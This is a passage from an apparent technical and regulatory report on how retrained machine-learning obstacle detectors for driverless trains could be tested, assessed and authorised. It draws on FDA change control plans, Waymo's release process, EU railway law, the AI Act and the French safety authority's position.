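3. They select new images, add rare and simulated scenes, and check the labels.
4. They train the model and measure its performance, robustness and uncertainty. If it fails a requirement, they go back to the data, the design or the training.
5. They combine the model with the conventional software and test the result in simulation, then on the train's own type of computer with real sensors.
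6. They test it on the track, first without letting it control the train and then in control.
7. They add the results to the safety case. If the independent assessment succeeds, the new version enters service.

*Continuous Development and Safety Assurance Pipeline for ML-Based Systems* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2024) turns the process into a software pipeline that detects a change, fetches the data, trains and checks the model, and packages it for testing. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* (Engel and Ortmeier, 2025) describes a platform that the company bridgefield contributed for evaluating models in a standard way. The pipeline also stores scenes that the model got wrong so that later runs can use them. If those scenes come from the test set, the supplier has to replace them in that set.

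People still make the main decisions. Safety engineers analyse how the system could fail, and specialists in railways, safety and AI agree on the thresholds. Experts interpret some of the data checks and examine whether the detector gives the right answers for the right reasons. The independent assessor then judges the whole case.

The safety case can keep up only if the supplier knows which model and data each piece of evidence belongs to. The process paper therefore calls for a store that links models, data and evidence. The links would let software find every result obtained with the old weights and replace it with the new one. Under the project's scheme, retraining with a new random seed would require new results on overfitting, robustness and explainability, among others. Retraining on new images would also require checks on labels, bias and coverage.

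Replacing a result automatically does not show that the new result still supports the claim above it. Suppose retraining raises the overall miss rate from 0.8 to 0.9 per cent, and the rate for people in fog from 2 to 6 per cent. The new model still meets an overall limit of 1 per cent, so the pipeline would pass it unless someone had written a separate requirement for fog. The process paper leaves open how to adapt the safety case automatically when the data or the operational domain changes, and how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system. Reusing those results would save a supplier the most time.

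### Shadow operation

In step six, the new model first runs in shadow mode, on a train that the approved system or a driver controls. Zeller and Schnitzer accept this as evidence that a model can cope with real operating data. The process paper sets no minimum duration or pass mark, and describes a plan rather than a trial. The project did most of its testing in simulation because test runs on working railways were hard to arrange.

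Shadow operation quickly reveals false alarms, slow responses and trouble with ordinary scenery, but it is a weak test for missed obstacles because trains meet so few. If 100 trains carry the new model for three months, they run 125,000 hours in total and, at one obstacle per 10,000 hours, meet 12 or 13. Even if the model detects them all, the supplier can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 21 per cent of obstacles. A model that missed one obstacle in 20, five times the safe.trAIn limit, would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting them all. The same trains would take six years to meet 300 obstacles.

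Shadow operation also has to reveal the new model's misses. Comparing the new model with the approved one reveals a miss only if the approved model detects the obstacle. Suppose each model misses 1 per cent of obstacles and their errors have a correlation of 0.60, the value that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for separately trained image classifiers. The approved model then also misses about 60 per cent of the obstacles that the new one misses, so the comparison does not reveal those misses. A driver's braking, a lidar or collision reports can reveal some of them. Trains that still have drivers are therefore the best place for shadow operation, even though drivers miss obstacles too.

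People must also review the disagreements. If the two models disagree once every ten hours, three months produce 12,500 recordings. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes more than 400 hours.

Shadow operation also cannot show how the train would behave under the new model's control. If the new model had been in control and had braked 200 metres earlier, the train would have approached the obstacle more slowly and the camera would have recorded different pictures. This is one reason the field test has a second stage, in which the new model controls the train.

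Recordings help with the shortage of real encounters. If the railway keeps the sensor data from every obstacle encounter, 100 trains will collect about 150 recordings in three years. The supplier can test each new model on them in an afternoon, provided it has kept them out of the training set.

### Which evidence survives?

The table applies the findings so far to the evidence in a perception model's safety case. "New weights" means another training run with only the random seed changed.

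| Evidence | New weights | New data | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Survive | Survive unless the operational domain changes | Survive; recheck the interface and response time |
| Data set | Survives | Checks on old images survive; check new images and the balance of the whole set | Survives if the images and labels suit the new network |
| Training process | Survives; record the new run | Survives if the tools and method stay the same | Justify the new design and any changed tools |
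| Model tests | Repeat all | Repeat all; keep test images out of training | Repeat all; check that the test methods still work |
| System tests | Repeat those that depend on perception | Same, with added scenes for the new conditions | Same, plus timing and hardware tests |
| Field data | Recordings and obstacle counts survive; the old model's safety record does not carry over | Same, but recordings used for training no longer count as tests | Same, if the sensors stay the same |

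For the autumn update described at the start, the supplier would keep the hazard analysis, the checks on the old images, the evidence about its tools and the brake tests. It would check the few thousand new images, rerun every perception test and start a new service record.

The evidence that still applies after retraining mostly concerns what went into the model and how the supplier built it. The supplier has to replace the evidence that the model detects obstacles. According to Röhrig, a safety case for a learned system relies more on tests than a conventional one does, so retraining removes the evidence that the case depends on most.

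## Can the retraining procedure be approved in advance?

A supplier has to test each new model, but it might need to agree with the assessor only once on which tests are enough. Under one proposal, the assessor approves a retraining procedure that specifies which changes the supplier may make and which tests every later model must pass. In one version, the supplier can then release any model that passes without going back to the assessor. American medical regulation already allows this. In a more cautious version, the assessor still reviews every model, but against criteria agreed in advance.

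### Change control plans for medical devices

A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing an authorised medical device. Congress created a statutory exception in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

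FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should reach afterwards. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few specific changes that they can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and deliver updates, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
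- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

The guidance illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retrain to reduce false alarms, with little or no loss in detecting dangerous episodes | Predict episodes before they start |
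| Skin lesion software | Run on more phones whose cameras meet a set specification | Use a thermographic camera, or let patients use the software themselves |
| Ventilator adviser | Retrain for patients with a particular condition | Do the same retraining, but judge the answers by a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube check on X-rays | Retrain to find more misplaced tubes | Detect collapsed lungs as well |

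The ventilator example shows that even a change listed in the plan will probably need a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. Selling the changed device without that submission would generally break US law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

The rules on testing are the most useful part for railways. Manufacturers should keep test data away from the developers and generally collect it at different sites from the training data. If they reuse a test set, the FDA asks how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Manufacturers should also compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out, but may test again if the cause lay outside the plan.

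The law also guards against gradual decline from one product to the next. A manufacturer may seek clearance by showing that its new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under that plan.

### Authorised plans and the latest guidance

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that uses machine learning to help staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for later modifications, almost three years before Congress put such plans into law. The official requirements for some types of device now include such a plan, according to *PCCPs*, a guide by the consultancy Innolitics.

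Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) presents the clearance of GE HealthCare's MIM Contour as an example of medical AI that can change without a new approval each time. "Self-updating" is a loose term, because a change plan can cover updates made by people as well as automatic ones. The FDA will also consider plans that let the same device change differently from one hospital to another. A railway should allow neither automatic nor local changes, because its testers could not examine the resulting models before trains used them.

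The FDA's guidance, reissued in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, keeps the same three parts. It also covers labelling and quality duties and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Other regulators may also adopt predetermined change control plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for authorities that want to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The principles apply only to software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The EU AI Act also makes some provision for changes that a provider determines in advance. The FDA's recommendations may change again, because guidance on AI is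 among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### How Waymo approves a release

Self-driving taxis resemble driverless trains more closely than X-ray software does, because they drive with nobody at the controls. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American operator Waymo decides whether to release new software. Waymo applies twelve criteria, on matters such as cybersecurity, traffic rules and behaviour near pedestrians. For one, engineers compare the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver on how well each avoids collisions. For another, they predict collisions per million miles at each level of severity and check whether the new release is worse than earlier ones.

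Specialists propose targets before each evaluation, a committee of senior managers reviews them, and an internal Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The board also decides how to introduce the release, and can cap the fleet's mileage, start with part of the fleet, or exclude conditions such as dense fog. Public authorities approve other things. Waymo told California's utilities commission in a filing that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved the company's operational domain in November 2025 and had also approved a new vehicle platform.

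Waymo's method is less mechanical than an FDA plan. The board weighs the criteria together, and none has formal priority, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, and Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready. A railway assessor who approves a procedure in advance needs numerical targets, because without them the assessor would be approving whatever the supplier later decides. The mileage cap and the staged introduction would suit a railway better.

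ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles, calls for developers to monitor the model in operation and validate it again after changing it. In aviation, the EU's safety agency EASA limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that developers freeze before approval, so a retrained model is a changed design. EASA allows approved design organisations to classify their own design changes and to approve minor ones under agreed procedures. This arrangement is the closest aviation comes to approving a procedure in advance. A supplier would struggle to classify new weights as a minor change under such a scheme, because they can alter the model's output for any image.

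### Differences on a railway

The FDA considers each device's risk, so a change that is suitable for one device's plan may not be suitable for another's. In the FDA's feeding tube example, the software only moves urgent X-rays up a radiologist's queue, and a mistake delays the reading for one patient. A mistake in train perception can do more harm, because a train that hits a fallen tree at 120 km/h can injure everyone on board.

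Both medical examples involve a radiologist or doctor, but a driverless train has no equivalent from the start. The radiologist still reads every X-ray, including those the software ranks low. The manufacturer of the skin lesion software needs a new submission to let patients use it themselves, because this creates risks that the plan did not address.

A group of hospitals that checks 50 feeding tubes a day collects 300 cases in six days. If each train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 100 trains needs six years to collect 300. A medical manufacturer can therefore notice a bad update from its results in service, whereas a railway has to rely much more on tests before release.

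**Responsibility.** The FDA authorises the device and the plan, and can act against a manufacturer that departs from either. On a European railway, the validator, the assessor, the railway company and a safety authority would all have to agree to the plan. After a collision, the supplier might blame the approved procedure, and the assessor might blame how the supplier carried it out. The plan should therefore name the person who makes each decision.

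### A draft plan for an obstacle detector

Suppose a supplier retrains a detector every three months for 100 trains, and the detector may miss at most 1 per cent of obstacles, as in safe.trAIn. The table sets out a possible plan. The assessor would still have to do the work in the last column for each release, because clause 9.2.4.6 of EN 50716 requires the maintenance procedures to cover the assessment of any modification at SIL 1 to SIL 4.

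| Item | Draft rule | Assessor's task for each release |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New or corrected images and a new training run, with the same sensors, network structure and training program | Confirm that the change qualifies, and evaluate whether it is major or minor |
| Operational domain | The same lines, speeds and weather | Confirm that the supplier has added nothing |
| Data rules | A known source for every image, a second check of 5 per cent of labels, no test images in training | Audit the records and a sample of the labels |
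| Unseen test data | 1,500 staged encounters, at most five misses | Run the test on data the supplier has not seen |
| Regressions | At most three newly missed encounters compared with the current model, no two of the same kind | Examine each one and the supplier's explanation |
| Cumulative limits | The same regression limit compared with the first approved model; at most 16 models tested | Check the comparison and keep count |
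| Stop and rollback | Return to the previous model after any missed obstacle, or if needless stops double | Confirm that the previous model still works with the current map and settings |
| Expiry | Two years or eight releases, whichever comes first | Confirm that the plan is still in force |

A model that misses exactly 1 per cent of obstacles would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of passing the test. The pass mark is this strict because repeated testing gives bad models more chances to pass. With at most 16 attempts, the total risk of passing such a model stays below 5 per cent. A model that misses 0.2 per cent would pass about 92 per cent of the time. If the supplier repeats a test after a failure, the repeat must count as an attempt, even if the supplier blames the failure on something outside the plan.

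The limit on regressions has to allow for ordinary variation between training runs. If two equally good models each miss three of the 1,500 encounters and share half of those misses, the newer one will miss one or two encounters that the older one detected. A limit of zero would therefore reject many sound models. Without the comparison with the first model, a detector could slip from no misses to five over several releases while meeting every other limit at each release.

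Keeping the test data secret conflicts with the duty to explain regressions, because the supplier cannot explain a miss it has not seen. The assessor could give the supplier each newly missed encounter and then replace it in the test set. Someone other than the assessor should stage and label the encounters, or the assessor would be judging its own work. At 30 encounters a day, staging all 1,500 takes 50 days, and replacing a quarter of them for each release takes about 13 days.

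The stop rule gives little protection against missed obstacles. The fleet meets about 50 obstacles a year, so a model that misses 1 per cent of them would take two years on average to miss one, and the plan would have expired by then. Even a model that missed one obstacle in five would typically run for about five weeks before its first miss, which might cause a collision. A staged introduction limits the harm but, like shadow operation, reveals little about misses. Ten trains using the new model for the first four weeks would run about 3,800 hours and probably meet no obstacle.

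The plan should also restrict changes that correct safety problems. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says that changes addressing safety issues or recalls do not belong in a medical plan. On a railway, this rule would exclude the update for wet leaves, which corrects a dangerous weakness, and perhaps most other retraining. A workable compromise would be for the assessor to review the cause of the weakness first, then let the supplier retrain under the plan if the existing tests can detect the weakness.

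### What the assessor can settle in advance

The maintenance plan cannot "cover" assessment by declaring that the assessor has already done it, because the rules require reassessment of each change (9.2.4.10) and evaluation of each major-or-minor decision (9.2.4.2). The same maintenance rules apply if the weights are treated as application data. A supplier therefore cannot release a retrained model based on the plan alone at SIL 1 to SIL 4, but it can at Basic Integrity, where EN 50716 requires no assessor.

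The cautious version fits the standard well. Clause 6.4.4.4 lets the assessor use an existing generic assessment plan, which must include pass and fail criteria. The assessor must also agree the scope and contents of the validation plan (6.4.4.12). These clauses let the two sides settle the tests, thresholds and form of the report once and reuse them for every release.

The plan may also help the supplier argue that retraining is a minor change. According to clause 9.2.4.2, the distinction between minor and major changes is used to decide whether the existing maintenance methods are adequate. Methods written specifically for retraining are more likely to be adequate than general ones. If the assessor accepts the argument, the supplier doesn't have to apply the whole standard to the software again.

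Agreeing the retraining procedure in advance saves the supplier the time it would have spent on disputes about method. The assessor can still reach an unfavourable result or ask for more tests, so the supplier cannot promise a release date.

### When a sound procedure produces an unsafe model

An assessor who approves a retraining procedure knows how the supplier will choose images and train the network, but not what the network will learn from them. Two runs of the same procedure can produce different models, so approving the procedure is weak evidence that either model is safe.

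Supporters can reply that approving the plan does not approve any model, because each model must pass its own tests. Those tests are good at catching a general decline in performance. A model that missed 2 per cent of obstacles, twice the limit, would almost never pass the draft test.

The reply is weaker when the misses are concentrated in a rare class. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a person in a wheelchair, and a new model misses every one of them. A test set that mirrors real encounters would contain one or two such people on average, and about 22 per cent of such test sets would contain none. The model could therefore miss them all and still meet the limit of five misses. Separate tests for each class solve this problem, but only for classes that somebody has thought of.

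An ordinary reassessment has much the same limitation, since an assessor cannot interpret the weights either. But the assessor can follow up on failures, for example by asking for 100 more scenes of people sitting on the track if both misses in a test were of that kind. A supplier that releases models automatically whenever they meet fixed pass marks loses this protection and has an incentive to train towards those marks.

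The reply therefore works for a modest target such as 1 per cent, as long as an assessor examines every model and can go beyond the plan. It fails if the model itself must miss fewer than one obstacle in 10,000, because the tests for each release would still be far too large. The bolder version is defensible only where a conventional checker keeps the train safe and the model needs only Basic Integrity. The plan would then mainly control how often the train stops unnecessarily.

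## What do law and safety authorities require, and what has been approved?

Public authorities decide which trains may run, and a retraining plan agreed between a supplier and its assessor does not bind them. Under EU law, Regulation 402/2013 governs how a railway assesses the risk of a change, and Regulation 2018/545 determines whether a changed train needs a new authorisation. Both cover new model weights as well as new brakes, but applying them takes judgement.

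### Is a retrained model a significant change?

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, as amended in 2015, makes the "proposer" responsible for assessing a change. The proposer is usually the railway company or infrastructure manager making the change, or the manufacturer applying for a vehicle authorisation. If the change affects safety and no national rule determines whether it is significant, the proposer decides by expert judgement. A significant change requires a full risk management process and an independent assessment. For any other change, the proposer only has to document the reasons for its decision.

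The regulation lists six criteria. For a retrained obstacle detector, most of them can point either way.

| Criterion | Suggests a significant change | Suggests the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | The train has no driver and hits whatever the model misses | A driver or separate checker would still stop the train |
| Novelty | The railway has never retrained a detector before | This is the eighth retraining by the same procedure |
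| Complexity | The output can change for any image | The code, hardware and interfaces stay the same |
| Inability to monitor | Obstacles are too rare for service to reveal a decline | Service quickly reveals false alarms |
| Inability to reverse | The operator has relaxed its rules to suit the new model | The operator can reinstall the old weights |
| Earlier changes not judged significant | The supplier has retrained several times since the last full assessment | There have been none |

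The regulation does not rank these criteria or set a score. If a driverless train depends on the model, the possible consequences and the difficulty of monitoring make it hard to defend calling a change "not significant". If a conventional checker keeps the train safe whatever the model outputs, "not significant" is reasonable. The proposer must still define the system carefully, because the first criterion counts only safety barriers outside the system under assessment, and a checker is outside only if the system is defined as the network alone rather than the whole detector.

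The railway's decision about whether a change is legally significant is separate from the supplier's decision about whether a software change is major or minor. Even if a railway judges a retraining not significant in law, the supplier still needs the software assessment that EN 50716 requires at SIL 1 to SIL 4.

### Accepting the risk

After a significant change, the proposer must show that each risk is acceptable. Thomas and Conrad reviewed the three methods for doing this, which are following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, and estimating the risk explicitly. The proposer can use one or more of them, and the assessment body is not allowed to impose a particular one.

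A code of practice must be relevant to the hazard. It must also be widely recognised in the railway sector, or the proposer has to justify it and the assessment body has to accept it. A railway could therefore offer UL 4600 as a code for perception, but the assessment body could reject it.

For a comparison, the reference system must have been proven in use to have an acceptable safety level. The previous model is the obvious candidate because it has the same functions and interfaces and runs on the same lines, but a model that the supplier replaces after three months will not have met enough obstacles to prove that its safety level is acceptable. The proposer must also show that the new model is at least as safe as the reference, which again requires testing the new model.

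For an explicit estimate, the regulation sets design targets for failures of electronic systems:

- If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, the target is at most one failure in a billion operating hours.
- If it could lead directly to a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is at most one in 10 million hours.

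A proposer that demonstrates that the system meets the target rate does not have to reduce the risk further, provided it also satisfies conditions on systematic faults and on how others use the system.

Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours. The detector is then allowed to miss at most one obstacle in 1,000 if a miss could kill one person, and one in 100,000 if it could derail a full train. To show that a detector meets the stricter limit, a supplier would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. The 1 per cent limit in safe.trAIn would allow one miss in a million hours, ten times the rate permitted for critical accidents, the kind that could kill one person.

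The regulation allows weaker targets. A railway can rely on barriers such as fences if they achieve the same level of safety, or show that a weaker target maintains the country's existing safety level. The second option could suit obstacle detection, but it depends on the disputed data about how well human drivers perform.

An explicit estimate must also be robust, meaning that small changes in its assumptions must not significantly change the requirements. This is difficult when the railway estimates how common obstacles are from a few encounters a year. If obstacles turn out to be twice as common as the railway assumed, the permitted miss rate halves.

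Besides meeting a numerical target, the proposer must control systematic faults through processes "defined in commonly acknowledged relevant standards". For railway software, that means EN 50716, whose challenges for machine learning remain unsolved.

### The assessment body

The assessment body judges whether the proposer applied the risk management process properly and whether the results are suitable. It can be an outside firm or an independent unit within the railway, but it normally needs accreditation or official recognition. It must be competent in every part of the railway that the change affects. For a retrained detector, that competence should include machine learning.

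The proposer decides how to take the conclusions of the body's report into account, and must justify and document any disagreement. It then declares in writing that it controls all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level. When authorising a vehicle after a significant change, a national safety authority must accept that declaration. It may not demand further checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

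These limits make the proposer's own judgement very important. An authority that suspects a retrained model now performs worse in fog may find it hard to demonstrate a substantial risk without its own test results.

An assessment body must not reopen another body's report on the same system if the conditions of use and the criteria for accepting risk are equivalent. This rule covers a detector that moves unchanged to a similar line, but it should not cover a retrained one, because the first body never examined its behaviour.

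### Does the train need a new authorisation?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/797 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires a new authorisation for an upgraded vehicle in any of three cases:

- The change moves certain technical parameters outside the permitted range.
- The change may adversely affect the vehicle's overall safety level.
- The technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), the EU's detailed technical rules for railways, require a new authorisation.

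*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/545* divides changes into four categories based on these conditions. The table follows the version consolidated in June 2020. The technical files mentioned in the table accompany the formal declarations that a vehicle's subsystems meet EU requirements.

| Category | Change | What follows | A retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Does not depart from the technical files | The authorisation and declarations stay valid | Fits only if the files do not identify the weights |
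| (b) | Departs from the files, but leaves the basic design characteristics alone and meets none of the three conditions | Update the files and repeat conformity checks where necessary | Fits if overall safety does not suffer |
| (c) | Alters a basic design characteristic but meets none of the conditions | Also register a new version of the vehicle type | Unlikely for new weights alone |
| (d) | Meets at least one condition | Apply for a new authorisation | Fits if overall safety may suffer |

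Replacing a part during maintenance falls outside these categories and needs no authorisation, but the new part must have identical functions and performance. A supplier could hardly use that exemption for retraining, which is meant to change performance.

The choice is usually between (b) and (d), and it depends on the meaning of "may be adversely affected". On a strict reading, almost any retraining belongs in (d), because nobody can rule out a decline before testing it. On a practical reading, the supplier tests the new model first and uses (b) if the results show no overall decline. The condition concerns the vehicle's overall safety level, so a few regressions need not put the release in (d) if improvements elsewhere outweigh them. The practical reading is sensible, but only if the tests are large enough to reveal a decline.

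The holder of the vehicle type authorisation, the vehicle's keeper or someone they appoint chooses the category of a change. The holder must keep the updated files available to the authorities. A keeper that does not hold the type authorisation must notify the authority of a category (b) or (c) change to its vehicles. The authority then has four months to demand an application for authorisation if the keeper chose the wrong category or gave too little information. A railway that installs a new model every three months would send its next notification before that period ended.

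Category (d) is impractical for frequent retraining. The authority has one month to check that an application is complete, and up to four months to decide once it has all the relevant information. A supplier with quarterly releases might have to submit its next application before the authority had decided on the last one. In its *Position Paper Vehicle Authorisation* (2026), CER, an association of European railways, calls for a simpler process that takes no more than five months. That would help with new trains but would still be too slow for quarterly releases.

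The EU Agency for Railways (ERA) authorises vehicles that run in several member states. For a vehicle that runs in only one, the applicant may choose the national authority instead. Before applying, a supplier can request an opinion on its proposed approach. The authorities must give this opinion within two months of confirming that the file is complete. The opinion could settle early which rules and assessments apply to a learned detector, but it does not authorise later models in advance.

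A camera fixed beside a level crossing falls under different rules from one on a train. When a railway upgrades trackside equipment, it sends the project file to the national safety authority, which decides whether a new authorisation is necessary. If retraining counts as an upgrade, the railway does not make that initial decision, although it might for a camera on a train.

### How the AI Act reaches railways

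The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, including many that serve as safety components of products. Most of those duties do not apply directly to railways. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and restated this exception. For high-risk systems in products covered by Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists the railway interoperability directive, only a few articles apply, covering classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws, along with some final provisions.

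An obstacle detector that brakes a train would count as a safety component, because its intended purpose is to prevent harm. One that only warns the driver probably would too. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, but a collision warning has a safety purpose.

The Act's main link to railways is *Article 106* (European Commission, online edition), which requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes new railway legislation on AI safety components. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover areas including risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Commission can adapt them, and Article 106 sets no deadline for doing so. A supplier will therefore probably meet them as part of a future TSI.

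The duty in Article 106 has applied since 27 July 2026. The Act's classification rules and main obligations for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, but for railway products only the classification rule in Article 6(1) takes effect then.

The Act's rules on modification do not bind railway products. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, except for changes that the provider determined in advance. This exception would seem to provide a legal basis for the retraining plans discussed earlier, but Article 43 does not apply to Section B products. It is also outside the section that the Commission must take into account when writing railway rules, although the Commission could adopt something similar.

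Even if the exception applied, it would fit a retrained release badly, because it concerns systems that continue to learn after entering service. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes these systems as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions, which a perception model with frozen weights does not do.

Two other changes in 2026 could help railway suppliers. Member states may now allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products to check whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. A state that does so must adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the provider must agree a test plan with the competent authority. The second change requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product law together. Those documents could eventually supply some of the verification methods that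 EN 50716 lacks.

### The French authority's position

*Artificial intelligence* (October 2023) is an early, non-binding position paper on learned systems from the French railway safety authority, EPSF. EPSF states that it "has no expertise in the field of machine learning" and wants to encourage discussion between machine learning specialists and railway safety specialists.

EPSF authorises a learned detector only as part of a whole vehicle or fixed installation. The applicant must therefore show how the train uses each of the detector's outputs. EPSF gives the example of a camera system with six possible outputs. If the system detects a person, animal, tree or rock, the train applies the emergency brake. If it detects no obstacle, the train continues as before. If it detects smoke, the train accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stationary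 train.

Confusing a rock with an animal does no harm in this example, because the train brakes for both. A false "no obstacle" or a false "smoke" could cause a collision, so the safety case needs accuracy figures for those two outputs, which a single score for the whole detector would hide. It needs them again after retraining, because the train would accelerate towards people whom the new model mistakes for smoke, although it would still stop for people mistaken for animals.

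EPSF sets four requirements, each with questions it cannot yet answer:

1. **Accuracy.** The applicant must demonstrate the accuracy of each output within a stated scope of use. EPSF does not know how many tests are enough, or how to show that the training images represent the real line.
2. **Monitoring.** Someone must check that accuracy lasts. Sensors age, a new windscreen may have a different tint, and the railway may introduce signals that look unlike those in the training images. EPSF asks whether the learned part needs a periodic review of its certification.
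3. **Reproducibility.** After an accident, investigators must be able to replay what the system did. For now, EPSF takes this to mean that the supplier freezes the model before service and the train records its inputs in a robust "black box".
4. **Human scrutiny.** Operators and investigators need the skills and tools to examine individual outputs critically.

When releases are frequent, an investigation may begin after the railway has replaced the model involved. To meet the third requirement, the supplier should therefore keep every released set of weights, together with the software and hardware needed to run it. The fourth requirement may be harder to meet, because TÜV Rheinland found that the value of safe.trAIn's saliency maps depended on who interpreted them.

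EPSF requires applicants to plan for when the training data no longer match the railway. Retraining would be the usual remedy, but EPSF's document does not discuss how to approve the retrained model. EPSF only asks whether the existing process for changes to the railway is "both necessary and sufficient" for monitoring the equipment that feeds the model.

Under a general principle of French law known as GAME ("globally at least equivalent"), a new or modified system may not lower the railway's overall safety level. GAME would permit some regressions if the system as a whole stayed at least as safe. But where the applicant makes an explicit safety demonstration, the rate of each hazardous situation must also stay below a limit based on its severity, so an improvement against one hazard cannot offset an unacceptable rate for another.

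EPSF staff argue much the same in a conference paper, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues' *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*. They find it difficult to envisage a formal proof of accuracy at present and assume that part of the safety argument will be statistical. They also suggest extending the concept of a vehicle's area of use, which now describes the network it can run on, to include conditions such as light and weather. If EU law adopted that suggestion, a supplier that retrained a detector to work in snow might have to apply for a larger area of use as well as show that the new model was safe.

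EPSF does not speak for other national authorities. For a train that crosses borders, ERA consults each national authority concerned. If an authority objects and ERA disagrees, they first seek a common position. If they can't agree, the authority can take the dispute to a board of appeal. If the authority wins, ERA must exclude the disputed part of the network from the authorisation. A learned detector could therefore be permitted on only one side of a border.

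### What has been approved?

Announcements about driverless trains often use "approved" and "certified" loosely. The documents a project may hold differ greatly in what they establish.

| Document | Who issues it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary authorisation | National safety authority, where national law requires one | The vehicle may run tests on the network |
| Safety assessment report | Assessment body | The body's findings on the risk process and its results |
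| Written declaration | Proposer | The proposer's own statement that it controls the identified risks |
| Vehicle authorisation | ERA or a national safety authority | The vehicle may enter the market and run in its area of use |

A supplier that calls its detector "certified" may mean that an assessor has examined it. Under EPSF's approach, the detector could enter service only as part of an authorised vehicle or installation.

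The German projects described earlier did not reach that stage. AutomatedTrain ended before system acceptance, and its detector on the Stuttgart S-Bahn ran only in shadow mode. The safe.trAIn consortium never intended to complete its safety case, so no authority had a finished case to rule on. CLEARSY's track checker is only a proof of concept.

The driverless Nuremberg U-Bahn and the Danish train-control module provide little precedent, because neither relies on learned perception.

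Approvals may exist beyond these cases, particularly for systems that warn a driver who still watches the track. But such an approval would be weak evidence for driverless use, because a driver can ignore a false warning and may see an obstacle that the detector misses. A driverless train needs another safeguard against both errors.
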